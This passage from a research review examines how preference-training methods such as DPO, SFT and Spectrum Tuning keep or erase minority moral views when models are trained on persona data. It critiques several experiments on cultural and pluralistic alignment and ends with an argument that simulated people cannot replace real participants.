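Both calculations assume that the model can represent any probabilities, that training reaches the lowest possible loss, and that each view is a single fixed text. Real training usually stops earlier, and real answers vary in wording, so DPO rarely removes a view this completely. SFT can also lose variety, as it did when Olmo 3 learned from only two teachers. The calculations show which way each method pushes the model.

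Sharpening the majority view is useful when disagreement comes from mistakes. In the chat data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this may have been random error. In that case, DPO works like a majority vote that removes errors. But on a moral question, the 30% who prefer B haven't made an error, so DPO would suppress a real moral view.

### Changing the weights or the penalty

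Giving the minority more weight doesn't solve the problem, because it mostly changes which view dominates. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) weights each rater's contribution to the loss according to how representative the panel should be. It also divides by the number of comparisons each rater made, so prolific raters have no extra influence. Developers could use the same correction for personas with unequal numbers of examples. But at *β* = 0.1, doubling the weight of the 30% still leaves A with 82%, and tripling it gives B 92.5%.

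A better solution is to change the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. Slocum and colleagues split this penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety (with strength *α*) and one that favours text the starting model finds likely (with strength *β*). They call the method Soft Preference Learning. The ideal odds become

(*P*<sub>0</sub>(A)/*P*<sub>0</sub>(B))<sup>*β*/*α*</sup> × (0.7/0.3)<sup>1/*α*</sup>.

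With *α* = 1, this gives 70% to A at any *β* if the starting model is evenly split between A and B. If the starting model instead gives A 90% of the time and *β* is 0.1, the result is 74%, which is much closer to the personas' preferences than DPO's result. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes another penalty with the same aim, for prompts where the answer depends on personal opinion.

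In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, Soft Preference Learning gave a better balance of quality and variety than DPO with a raised sampling temperature. But quality still fell as variety increased, and the method worked best at settings between ordinary DPO and *α* = 1. Fully proportional answers may therefore make the model a worse assistant. The main experiments used general chat and maths, so they don't show how large the loss of quality would be for moral questions.

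### Keeping or removing the persona

If the persona stays in the prompt, the bus driver's answer and the nurse's belong to different prompts, so DPO can make each answer more likely for the matching persona. This suits a steerable model, although the model may go back to its old answer when a user doesn't describe anyone.

The 70/30 calculation still applies to personas with identical descriptions. If the prompt says only "a Catholic nurse", and 70% of the Catholic nurses in the data prefer A, DPO at *β* = 0.1 pushes the model towards giving A for nearly all of them. To prevent this, the description has to include whatever separates the 70% from the 30%, such as a relevant experience or value. Otherwise SFT is safer, because it ideally reproduces the 70/30 split.

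Removing the persona works for training a distributional model with SFT if the examples follow the target proportions. It doesn't produce an Overton pluralistic model, because each answer still gives one person's view. Training that kind of model requires examples that set out several views in a single answer, which a model could write by combining the answers of several personas.

A developer can also keep the persona in some training examples and remove it from others. A steerable model can produce a distribution of views without separate training if the developer draws personas in the right proportions and asks the model to answer as each one.

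### One model or several

A developer can train a separate model for each group instead of naming the group in the prompt. Adapters reduce the computing resources this requires by adding a small set of trainable weights to a shared model whose original weights stay fixed. Agarwal and colleagues trained one model per country but take no position on whether this is better than a single model that receives the country in the prompt.

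Training a separate model for each country prevents a large country from outvoting a small one, but a majority within a country can still outvote everyone else there, because DPO combines the preferences of 100 respondents who disagree. PLURAL's country models also lost much of the variation between countries, even though they were trained separately. Someone has to decide which model each user gets, which is hard for cases such as a Brazilian in Japan, and each group needs enough data to train its own model.

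A single model can apply what it learns from one group to others, and its prompts can combine traits that have no separate adapter. Tan and colleagues used this approach when they trained models on some Singaporean subgroups and tested them on others. However, a single model may give groups with little data the answers of larger groups.

### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen and colleagues designed Spectrum Tuning to teach a model whole distributions of answers. The training collection covers more than 90 tasks and has four kinds of data:

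- answers that vary from person to person, such as opinions and chat preferences;
- interchangeable texts of one type, such as poems in a particular format;
- random draws from a known distribution;
- problems that require reasoning under uncertainty.

Each training sequence starts with a description of the task, followed by several answers from the same source in random order. If the source is a person answering a survey, the questions appear too. The model learns only from the answers. Training makes a single pass through the data because repeated passes can lead a model to memorise examples instead of estimating how common they are.

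The model has only the description when it predicts the first answer, so it has to spread its probability over every answer that fits. It can then use each answer to narrow down the next. For example, if someone has said that children should be obedient, the model can adjust its prediction of that person's view on respect for elders. In a random 20% of sequences, the researchers remove the description and the model learns only from the second answer onwards. This is similar to training with and without a persona in the prompt.

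They started from the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows averages over the three models.

| Measure | Base model | Standard post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from target distributions (0 is a perfect match) | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Distinct valid answers per 100, from a description | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Distinct valid answers per 100, from a description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

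Most of the target distributions came from people, and none of their sources appeared in training. In 21 comparisons with base models, Spectrum Tuning matched the targets more closely in 10, similarly well in 10 and less closely in 1. Training on the varied data gave a closer match than training on the same amount of data from ordinary tasks in the same format, with average distances of 0.086 and 0.111.

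Spectrum Tuning can therefore provide both distributional and steerable pluralism, but the tuned models generally did worse than standard post-trained ones on tasks with one correct answer, and they often ignored instructions such as "in five words".

Persona-conditioned data would fit the format well. A developer could put the persona in the description, followed by that persona's answers to many questions. PERSONA and PLURAL both provide about 200 examples per person. The method would also readily reproduce the faults of simulated people, including their excessive consistency.

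### Training on different groups' ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) shows how choices about human feedback affect the trained model. In its experiment, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to gender-related questions on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. People who rated the same answer disagreed in 85% of cases.

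The researchers used DPO to train separate versions of seven models on equal amounts of data from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White people's ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black people's. The choice of raters therefore affects the model even when every group sees the same answers. But people within each group also disagreed a lot. Their agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a model for one group still has to combine conflicting preferences.

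The researchers also compared ways of handling disagreement between raters.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes training more effective, because using every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using the majority rating. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, since using every rating also gave the model more data, while requiring full agreement discarded most of it. Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, even though it erases individual disagreement, so the benefit may come from recording how strongly people felt. In a separate comparison, a five-point scale also worked better than a yes-or-no scale (−0.242 against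 −0.198).

DPO outperformed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers against each other. When the models trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. This doesn't show that DPO preserves views better, because the researchers generated answers at a temperature of 0, where a model picks the most likely word at each step. They therefore measured how the model's usual answer changed, and a model that had lost every minority view could have scored just as well.

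### Repeated retraining with several preferences

Developers often let a model generate answers, keep the best and train the next model on them. If they always judge quality by the same standard, repeating this can leave the model with a narrow set of answers. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, show mathematically that alternating between different preferences can prevent this.

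1. The model generates a pool of candidate answers.
2. The developer picks one of two preferences at random, the first with probability *q* and the second with probability 1 − *q*.
3. The chosen preference gives every candidate *x* a score *r*(*x*), and the developer selects one candidate with probability proportional to e<sup>*r*(*x*)</sup>.
4. After many such selections, the next model trains on the selected answers.

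With a very large pool, one round multiplies the probability of each answer by

*q* e<sup>*r*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)</sup>/*Z*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *q*) e<sup>*r*<sub>2</sub>(*x*)</sup>/*Z*<sub>2</sub>,

where each *Z* is the average of e<sup>*r*(*x*)</sup> over the model's current answers. Unlike DPO without personas, this never merges the two preferences into one score. Each preference selects its own winners, and the model then learns from them much as in SFT.

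The proof assumes that each preference has its own set of near-best answers, that the two sets do not overlap, and that the starting model already produces some answers from both. It also assumes that all other answers lose probability in every round, that each set scores clearly higher than the other under its own preference, and that the model learns the selected distribution exactly.

Under these conditions, answers outside the two sets disappear. Let *g* be the smallest gap between the scores a preference gives to its own set and to the other one, and let *κ* = e<sup>−*g*</sup>. If *g* is the same for both preferences, the final share of the first set lies between

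(*q* − *κ*)/(1 − *κ*) and *q*/(1 − *κ*).

For *q* = 0.7 and *g* = 3, the share is between 68% and 74%, and it approaches 70% as the gap grows. Falahati and colleagues show that the shares then also solve a weighted Nash bargaining problem, a standard economic model of fair compromise.

If *g* is only 1, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the minority view survives. In general, a view with share *s* has a guarantee only if *κ* is smaller than *s*, which means that its holders must choose their own answers over the other side's at odds of more than 1/*s* to 1. That threshold is about 3.3 to 1 for a 30% minority and 100 to 1 for a 1% minority. Rare views could survive without such strong preferences, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

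Experiments only partly support the theory. In a simple simulation with two clusters of points, both clusters survived when they were far apart but merged into a compromise when they were close. In an image experiment with two preferred types of picture, entropy, a measure of variety, was 1.098 when both preferences had equal weight but fell to 0.036 when one had a weight of 30%. A 70/30 split would give an entropy of 0.61, whereas 0.036 corresponds to a split of about 99.4 to 0.6. The 30% preference had almost vanished, perhaps because a real model doesn't learn the selected distribution exactly.

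The text experiments used preferences for different answer lengths, and then for helpfulness and safety. With helpfulness and safety weighted equally, a small Qwen model kept more varied wording and stayed competitive on both goals over 30 rounds. None of the experiments involved conflicting moral views.

Generated personas may not meet the theory's assumptions. If the model never writes an answer that a religious minority would choose, selection cannot add it, and models tend to write candidates that express similar values. Personas from one model may also share its tendency to favor balanced answers. The bus driver and the nurse might both accept advice to consider respite care and talk to the family, so this compromise could become more probable while their distinct answers become less probable. Caricatured personas would easily meet the requirement for different preferences, but the process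 would then preserve the caricatures. Before relying on the theory, a developer should use real members' choices to measure how strongly each group prefers its own answers.

### Adding views only when the model answers

A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and supply the different views when a question arrives. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) does this with six smaller community models, trained on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. Each writes a comment on the question, and the main model uses the comments in one of three ways:

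- for Overton pluralism, it combines them all into one answer;
- for steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best fits the requested group or value and answers from it;
- for distributional pluralism, it gives a separate set of answer probabilities for each comment, and the system averages them using each community's share of the population.

The combined answers covered 68.5% more of the relevant values on average. When steered towards American demographic groups, the post-trained ChatGPT model matched the group's most common survey answer 56.4% of the time, compared with 53.1% without the community models. Gains were largest for political parties, as expected from the training text. Developers can add a model for a missing community later without retraining the others. However, each community contributes only one comment, so disagreement within it is lost.

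*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem using personas, without additional training. For each survey question, a language model chooses relevant traits, such as religion or education. The method combines these traits into groups and estimates each group's size by multiplying the national shares of its traits. This assumes the traits are independent, so the estimates can be badly wrong for groups such as highly educated members of a poor minority. A language model removes implausible combinations, then writes a persona and several different perspectives for each remaining group. A model then predicts answer probabilities from each perspective, and the method averages them within groups and then across groups.

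On 28,763 combinations of country and question, the predictions were 8.4% to 26.4% closer to real opinion than Modular Pluralism's, depending on the model and question set. In three of four comparisons on new questions, they were also closer than the predictions of models fine-tuned on real opinion data. With Mistral 7B, however, fine-tuning was clearly better, with a distance from real opinion of 0.217 compared with 0.292.

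Counting every group equally worked slightly better overall than weighting groups by size. With Qwen3 14B, the distance was 0.276 with equal weights and 0.284 with weights based on size. Wu and colleagues found that errors were larger for more heavily weighted groups, so correct weights would have amplified the worst predictions. A close match to national opinion is therefore weak evidence that the simulated groups are right.

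Personas added at answer time are easy to correct. If a community withdraws its consent, the developer can delete its personas immediately. But every question requires many extra model calls, and the answers still depend on how well an unchanged model can simulate people. Demographic Pluralism predicts survey percentages and doesn't test whether the written perspectives give a group's real reasons.

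### Matching the method to the goal

| Method | Pluralism it can deliver | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, persona removed | Distributional | Wrong proportions in the data carry over |
| SFT, persona kept | Steerable, or distributional by sampling personas | The model may ignore parts of the description |
| SFT on answers that combine several views | Overton | Someone has to choose which views to include |
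| DPO, persona removed | None reliably where personas disagree | The majority view takes over |
| DPO, persona kept | Steerable | People with the same description become too similar |
| Separate adapters | Steerable between groups | Minorities within each group disappear |
| Spectrum Tuning | Distributional and steerable | Weaker performance as an assistant |
| Retraining with several preferences | Distributional if preferences are far apart | Rare views can vanish |
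| Modular Pluralism | All three | One comment stands for a whole community |
| Demographic Pluralism | Distributional | Depends on the unchanged model's stereotypes |

For a general assistant, SFT is the safer way to teach different moral views. If the developer also wants to use DPO to make answers clearer or more helpful, both answers in a pair should defend the same position and differ only in quality, so that DPO doesn't train the model to prefer one moral view. Training could still shift the balance between views, so the developer should measure that balance before and after DPO.

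## What models trained on persona data have shown

Comparing a model before and after training shows that it has changed, but not that the personas caused the change or that the new model can express more outlooks. A convincing experiment needs five things:

- the untrained model, scored in the same way;
- a prompting baseline, since asking a model to answer for a Brazilian costs almost nothing and may work as well as training it;
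- a model trained on an equal amount of data from real people, or data based on their survey answers, to show what simulated people add or lose;
- a test that is independent of the models that wrote the data;
- separate measures of average fit and of spread.

No experiment described below has all five, but PLURAL comes closest.

### Five models for five countries

Agarwal and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and used DPO to train a separate adapter for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They trained each adapter for one pass through its country's triplets, with *β* = 0.1.

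They tested the models against GLOBE, a survey of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies that played no part in the training data. It rates societies from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions, such as how much they reward performance. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, 100 per dimension. One asked whether to give bonuses equally or by merit. GPT-5 Mini then rated every answer on the same scale. The error of model *m* for country *c* is

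error(*m*, *c*) = (1/9) Σ<sub>*d*</sub> |*r*<sub>*m*</sub>(*d*) − *g*<sub>*c*</sub>(*d*)|,

where *r*<sub>*m*</sub>(*d*) is the model's average rating on dimension *d* and *g*<sub>*c*</sub>(*d*) is the country's GLOBE score.

Training cut this error in all five countries, by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India), and every reduction was statistically significant. Telling the untrained model which country the user came from cut it by only 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not significant. Putting the country's GLOBE scores in the prompt gave the model the answers to the test, but it often did no better than the untrained model. A stronger model might make better use of those scores, so this result doesn't show that prompting fails in general.

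The team also trained on real people's preferences from the Community Alignment data set. This training produced a moderate gain for India and none for Brazil, even though the data set supplied 53,988 training pairs for India, about three times as many as PLURAL. But those preferences concern AI answers in general and don't isolate values, so the result doesn't compare real and simulated people on the same questions.

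The headline figures have three other limitations. Training on the Brazilian data cut the error by only 6.7% and 6.0% in two Qwen models, although the team didn't adjust the training settings for them. The Llama models improved on average on seven of the nine dimensions, but gender equality hardly changed, and humane orientation, which is about how much a society values kindness and generosity, got worse. The training therefore failed on two of the most obviously moral dimensions. The test also wasn't fully independent, because the judge, GPT-5 Mini, was one of the three models that wrote the triplets. Its ratings agreed closely with those of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-v3.2, but DeepSeek-v3.2 had also written triplets. Human evaluators also found the trained models' answers more typical of their countries overall, so the judge's bias is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

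### Closer to each country, but not to its distinctiveness

The five trained models remained very similar to one another. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the average distance between two countries' GLOBE profiles, which was 0.494, and the average distance between two of the trained models, which was 0.089. The models therefore kept

0.089 / 0.494 ≈ 18%

of the variation between the countries. An invented example with a single dimension shows how this can happen while the errors fall sharply.

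| | A | B | C | Average error | Average distance between the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real countries | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | | 0.67 |
| Untrained model | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Three separate models | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| One shared model | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.33 | 0 |

The separate models cut the error by 73% but keep only 20% of the variation. Most of the improvement comes from correcting a mistake the untrained model makes about all three countries. A single model that gave everyone the same answer would still cut the error by 67%.

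Something similar may have happened with PLURAL. The untrained model's error for India was 1.304, more than two and a half times the average distance between two of the five countries, so it could have improved a lot just by moving towards a region that all five share. Even the fully trained Indian model, with an error of 0.943, was further from India than the countries typically are from each other. Part of that distance may not reflect values, since GLOBE scores come from managers' questionnaires and the models' scores come from an AI judge's ratings of written advice.

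Scoring every trained model against all five countries would show how much each one learned about its own. If the Japanese model were no closer to Japan than the Indian model was, the separate data would have taught them very little. The scores would also show whether the remaining 18% of variation is in the right directions, which average distance doesn't measure.

The choice of DPO explains part of the loss, because at a low *β* it pushes a model towards the majority preference. When the team used SFT on the preferred answers instead, the models kept 23% of the variation after one pass through the data, only five percentage points more than after one pass of DPO. A second pass of SFT raised this to 30%, so the models may not have finished learning after the first. The team didn't report DPO with two passes.

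*From Surveys to Narratives (2025)* found a similar loss with data from the World Values Survey. Training on this data improved models' performance on tasks such as recognising offensive language, but tended to make their behaviour across cultures more alike. The survey answers may be part of the cause, because answers from distinct cultures can form overlapping clusters in a model's representations.

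These experiments measured differences between countries. Agarwal and colleagues checked variety among respondents within a country only in the training data, not in the finished models. They also had each model give its most likely answer to every dilemma, so a view held by 30% of Brazilians could have disappeared without affecting the score. Because they trained each model on data from one country, the experiments didn't test whether a single model can represent many outlooks.

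### Real survey answers or invented personas

Agarwal and colleagues generated a second Indian data set from PersonaHub to test whether the survey answers mattered. They selected about 1,300 personas whose descriptions contained "india" and put them through the same two writing steps, using the same three generating models. They then trained one model on 5,000 of the resulting triplets and another on 5,000 from PLURAL.

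| Training data | Error for India | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| PersonaHub, 5,000 triplets | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| PLURAL, 5,000 triplets | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| PLURAL, all 18,096 triplets | 0.943 | −27.7% |

This is the most direct evidence that data from invented personas can move a model towards a real population, and that data based on real people's answers works better. Data from invented personas produced about two fifths of the gain from the same number of survey-based examples.

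Better questions could explain part of PLURAL's advantage, though. Its generating models received the survey's questions, on subjects such as work, family and obedience, as well as the answers. The models using PersonaHub received only a short description and had to generate their own moral question. The comparison lacks a condition that gives the models a PersonaHub persona and the survey's questions without anyone's answers. The selection of personas was also crude, because a search for "india" also matches "Indiana". The comparison covers one country and has no error bars, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

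### Earlier models of many cultures

Three projects from 2024 tried different ways of getting cultural variety into training data. *CultureLLM (2024)* took a small set of World Values Survey questions with each culture's answers, had a model reword the questions, and trained a separate model for each culture, such as Arabic or Turkish. The reworded questions kept their original answers, so they added no new views. Each question also had only one answer per culture, so the data left out people who disagreed with that answer.

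*CulturePark (2024)* generated discussions of such questions between simulated people from different cultures, then refined them into training data. In one discussion, Lily partly agrees with another speaker, Abdul, and sums up her aim as "a balance between family expectations and personal happiness". On average, about 81% of statements in the discussions expressed cross-cultural understanding. This approach may not preserve disagreement well, because a model trained on the discussions could learn the compromise better than either original position. Agarwal and colleagues also object that the answers come from the model's knowledge of cultures, which may be incomplete or stereotyped.

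The third project, CultureSPA, comes closer to a single pluralistic model. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, used no outside answers at all:

1. Llama 3 8B wrote about 13,000 new multiple-choice questions, using 260 from the World Values Survey as examples.
2. It answered each question once without a culture, and once as a person from each of 18 countries.
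3. The researchers kept an answer only if naming the country had changed it. This left 62,127 examples, about 27% of the total.
4. They used SFT to train either one model for all 18 countries, with the country in the prompt, or a separate model for each.

They report that the joint model worked better than the separate ones, so sharing a model across countries need not make it worse. But the gains from training were small. On a scale from 0 to 100 for closeness to each country's majority answers, the average rose from 66.22 to 67.29, or to 68.01 when the model generating the data had also considered how the cultures relate to one another. Adding those relations to the prompt without training gave 67.50, and training raised that by at most 0.27 points. With the simpler prompt and data, the scores for Germany, China, Ethiopia and New Zealand fell.

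The third step discards every question on which the country made no difference, which could also bias the model by teaching it that nationality nearly always matters. This could further exaggerate differences between groups, which simulated data already tends to overstate. A score based on majority answers wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Finding values without human labels

Mahbub and colleagues also relied on information already in a model, but they put the inferred answers into the prompt as examples instead of training the model. Their method starts by assigning a group random answers to a set of questions. A base model then estimates how predictable each answer is from all the others. The method changes answers one at a time and mostly keeps changes that make the whole set more predictable, though early on it accepts some that make it less predictable to avoid getting stuck. A chat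 model receives the best set and answers new questions for the same group.

With Llama 3.1 70B, these examples worked about as well as examples with correct survey answers. Accuracy was 71.7% against 71.2% on questions from 13 countries, and 81.9% against 81.0% for American political groups. To find out why, the researchers changed some of the inferred answers so that the set was just as accurate but less coherent. Accuracy fell by about eight points on both surveys, which made it no better on the international questions than with no examples.

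The method was least accurate for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. For these countries, the researchers added four real survey answers to questions where the model was least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 points to 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the four questions at random. For Britain, accuracy was 76% with the selected questions and 61% with random ones. The researchers suggest that accuracy was low because the model has seen too little text about some populations, but this is an unlikely explanation for Britain.

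These survey tests used each group's most common answer both as the "correct" answer and for scoring. The method is therefore good at finding a group's typical position, perhaps partly because it rewards consistency. Simulated people already tend to be more consistent than real ones, so a developer who used the inferred answers to generate training data could make that fault worse. The method also worked less well with smaller models. With the smallest OLMo model, the inferred examples lowered performance on three of the four data sets.

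### Several generating models

A developer could instead seek variety by using several models to generate the data. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* tested this by fine-tuning two Llama models on answers to the same general questions. The answers came from people, from a single Llama model, or from four models of similar size. The researchers then used an untuned Llama to measure the perplexity of the new models' output. Perplexity is 1 for text that a model predicts perfectly and rises as the text becomes less predictable.

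For the smaller model, average perplexity was 1.26 after training on one generator, 1.38 after training on four and 2.68 after training on human answers. Using four generators therefore covered

(1.38 − 1.26) / (2.68 − 1.26) ≈ 8%

of the distance from one generator to human data. For the larger model, the corresponding figure was between 9% and 20%, depending on the size of the generators. Models trained on several generators were also better at predicting human text than those trained on one.

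The benefits are real but small, and they may not come from diversity alone. The single generator was always a Llama, so the model was learning from its own family, while three of the four generators in the mixed condition came from other families. Training on data from one unrelated model would show whether the benefits come from mixing generators or from using other families. Perplexity is also a poor measure of values, since an unusual phrase can raise it as much as an unusual opinion. The experiment used only SFT, so it is unclear whether the added variety would remain after DPO. Mixing generators is an easy precaution, but developers still need to decide which views the data should contain.

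### From simulated users to real ones

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used few-shot preference optimization to test whether a model trained to please simulated people would also please real ones. Each training example contains several choices that one simulated user made between pairs of answers, followed by a new pair. The model learns to predict from these choices which new answer the user would prefer. In one version, it first writes a description of the user, such as "family-oriented", and uses it to answer.

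The team generated more than a million simulated preferences. To make the answers differ, they had a model list several viewpoints on each question before writing, which produced more variety than raising the temperature. If a persona was too vague to have a clear preference, they kept adding detail until it did.

The resulting models beat unpersonalised ones in 87% of comparisons for simulated users and 70% for real people. Chance would give 50%, so training on simulated users did help real ones, but the advantage over chance fell from 37 percentage points to 20. The true drop may be larger or smaller, because the 87% also covers tasks such as film reviews, while the 70% covers only open-ended questions.

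Refining vague personas may cause some of the gap. Real people are often undecided, and a model trained only on users with firm preferences may infer too much from a few choices. Singh and colleagues found that successful transfer needed data that was highly diverse and consistent for each user, so removing the consistency wouldn't be a simple solution.

The experiment is encouraging for personalised assistants, but it is only indirect evidence about moral views because Singh and colleagues chose general questions, and they contrast their work with research on values and controversial subjects. A person's preference for a simple explanation may be much easier to infer than their reason for opposing divorce. Singh and colleagues also note that work on the PERSONA testbed had not shown that a model trained on it personalises its answers effectively.

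### A score of 99.6%

*DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), first posted as *MVPBench*, reports the highest score in this literature, but that score is also one of the least informative. The dataset is based on the stated preferences of real users in about 75 countries. GPT-4o turned these into questions, each with one answer that suited the user and one that deliberately didn't. After DPO training on part of this data, Llama 2 7B's score on the rest rose from 44.08% to 99.60%.

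The score is the percentage of pairs in which the probability of the suitable answer, relative to the other answer, is higher under the trained model than under a reference model. This is the percentage of pairs where the DPO margin *m* is above 0. DPO training directly raises this margin, so the score mostly confirms that the training ran properly on similar data. The score also doesn't measure the size of the change. A pair counts as a success even if the suitable answer only goes from being a thousand times less likely than the other answer to 999 times less likely. By the published formula, an untrained model compared with itself should score 0, so the starting figure of 44.08% must come from some other comparison.

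Liang and colleagues' other tests give a more modest picture.

| Model | Own score | Written answer resembles the suitable one | Separate preference benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.08% → 99.60% | 5.87% → 26.60% | 50.47% → 54.90% |
| Llama 2 13B | 47.91% → 99.62% | 5.95% → 31.12% | 51.58% → 56.01% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 49.91% → 99.58% | 13.84% → 19.97% | 50.74% → 52.92% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 49.51% → 99.66% | 23.69% → 27.81% | 51.01% → 55.04% |

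When the trained models had to write their own answers, fewer than a third of those answers closely resembled the one that suited the user. On a benchmark that Liang and colleagues hadn't created, the models gained 2 to 4 points. A revised version of the paper reports 78% to 89% on the benchmark's own score, which is still high. It also reports that people identified the intended answer 97% of the time when they had a clear preference, which supports the quality of the data but also suggests that the two answers are easy to tell apart.

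Even a perfect result would be little evidence of moral diversity, because the seven "values" are creativity, fluency, factuality, diversity, safety, personalisation and helpfulness. Two users can have identical profiles and disagree about every moral question.

### Training on real proportions

Experiments with human data suggest what persona-conditioned data would have to match. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small Llama model, without personas, to directly reproduce the percentages of Americans who chose each answer to Pew questions. On questions the model hadn't seen, the average Wasserstein distance between its answers and the real ones fell from 0.22 to 0.13 after training. Adjusting a single sampling temperature for all questions reduced the distance only to 0.17, so the model had learned more than to spread its answers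 out.

Open-ended questions were harder. On questions from the game show *Family Feud*, the untrained model gave no answer that matched a human one about 30% of the time. Training reduced this to 20% on new questions, but the model also lost some of its creative ability. Improvements carried over best between related subjects, such as politics and trust in institutions, so training on family dilemmas may not preserve the range of views on euthanasia.

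Jo measured the spread of answers in a single general model, which PLURAL's experiments did not do. But an average distance can miss rare views. On one question, 3.9% of Americans said the government should not increase spending on education. If a model moved that 3.9% to the neighbouring option, "a lower priority", the distance would rise by at most 0.04, well below the average error that remained after training. A developer who wants to preserve this view has to count how often the model gives that answer.

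None of these experiments trained one general model on many personas and then checked whether it could express minority moral views and the reasons behind them.

### Results by study

| Study | Source of diversity | Training method | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, five countries | 100 survey respondents per country | DPO, one model per country | Error against GLOBE | Down 15.7% to 27.7% |
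| Agarwal and colleagues, five countries | The same respondents | DPO or SFT | Variation between countries kept | DPO 18%; SFT 23% after one pass, 30% after two |
| Agarwal and colleagues, India | PersonaHub or survey respondents, 5,000 triplets each | DPO | Error against GLOBE | Down 7.0% with PersonaHub, 18.1% with survey respondents |
| Xu and colleagues | The model's own answers for 18 countries | SFT with the country in the prompt | Closeness to majority answers, out of 100 | Up 0.15 to 1.79 points over the same prompt without training |
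| Mahbub and colleagues | Answers inferred by the model | None, examples in the prompt | Accuracy on majority answers in 13 countries | 71.7%, against 71.2% with real survey answers |
| *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* | One generator, four generators or people | SFT | Perplexity of the smaller model's output | 1.26, 1.38 and 2.68 |
| Singh and colleagues | Simulated users' choices | Few-shot preference optimization | Comparisons won against unpersonalised models | 87% for simulated users, 70% for real ones |
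| Liang and colleagues | Real users' preferences, expanded by GPT-4o | DPO | Own score and a separate benchmark | About 99.6% on its own score; gains of 2 to 4 points on the other |
| Jo | Real survey percentages, no personas | Fine-tuning on whole distributions | Distance from real answers | 0.22 before, 0.13 on new questions after |

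## Whether simulated people can stand in for real participation

Better personas and training methods could make simulated people more accurate, but some researchers would object to using them in place of real people, because taking part in a project gives people more than a chance to have their opinions recorded.

### What people lose when a simulation replaces them

In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 13 papers and three commercial products that explored using language models in place of human participants. Fourteen of the 16 mentioned faster or larger studies, eight mentioned lower costs, eight mentioned more diverse data, and six mentioned protecting people from harm. The review's main objection to such proposals has four steps.

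1. People who take part can refuse, withdraw, complain, influence a project's aims and report abuses. Being asked also recognises them as people whose views matter.
2. A simulation supplies at most information about their views.
3. A developer who replaces participants with simulations therefore takes the rest away, even if the simulations are accurate.
4. People have a claim to these powers over technology that affects them, so the loss matters.

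Simulating people more accurately doesn't make the simulation a substitute for their participation. If a model could predict every vote in an election, a government could cancel the election and appoint the predicted winner. The result would be the same, but voters would have lost their power to decide it.

The argument is easier to challenge on how much power participants have in practice. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people to talk to language models and rate the answers. They acknowledge that "participation remains thin", because people who give such feedback rarely share in the profits. Someone paid to pick the better of two answers has little say in what the company builds, so replacing that person with a simulation removes a wage and a right to refuse, but not much influence. Agnew and colleagues argue that even these workers can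 withhold their data or report something unethical to a regulator or journalist, which a model playing their part would not do.

Some evidence suggests that people care about being asked. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM's participants back after two years, and 530 took part. They rated the acceptability of different ways of personalising a chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 74.2 for using preferences they had stated themselves and 52.5 for inferring their preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history. These people had volunteered twice, so they may value being asked more than most people do.

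People don't expect a say in how every product is made, so a claim to one needs a reason. That claim is stronger when a product is meant to represent people's views, as with persona-conditioned data, which presents moral arguments as the views of a described group.

### Separating participation from accuracy

Critics often make this argument alongside the argument that simulations are inaccurate. Imagining a perfect simulation separates the two.

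| Objection | Would a perfect simulation remove it? |
|---|---|
| Simulated members of a group vary too little | Yes |
| Personas give reasons that members would not | Yes |
| An older model misses recent changes in opinion | Yes |
| Nobody asked the group whether to simulate it | No |
| Members can't correct what a model argues in their name | No |
| Survey respondents didn't agree to this use of their answers | No |

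Agnew and colleagues treat inaccuracy as a practical obstacle that better models may overcome. Nearly all the evidence on accuracy, including evidence of errors for particular groups, concerns this obstacle.

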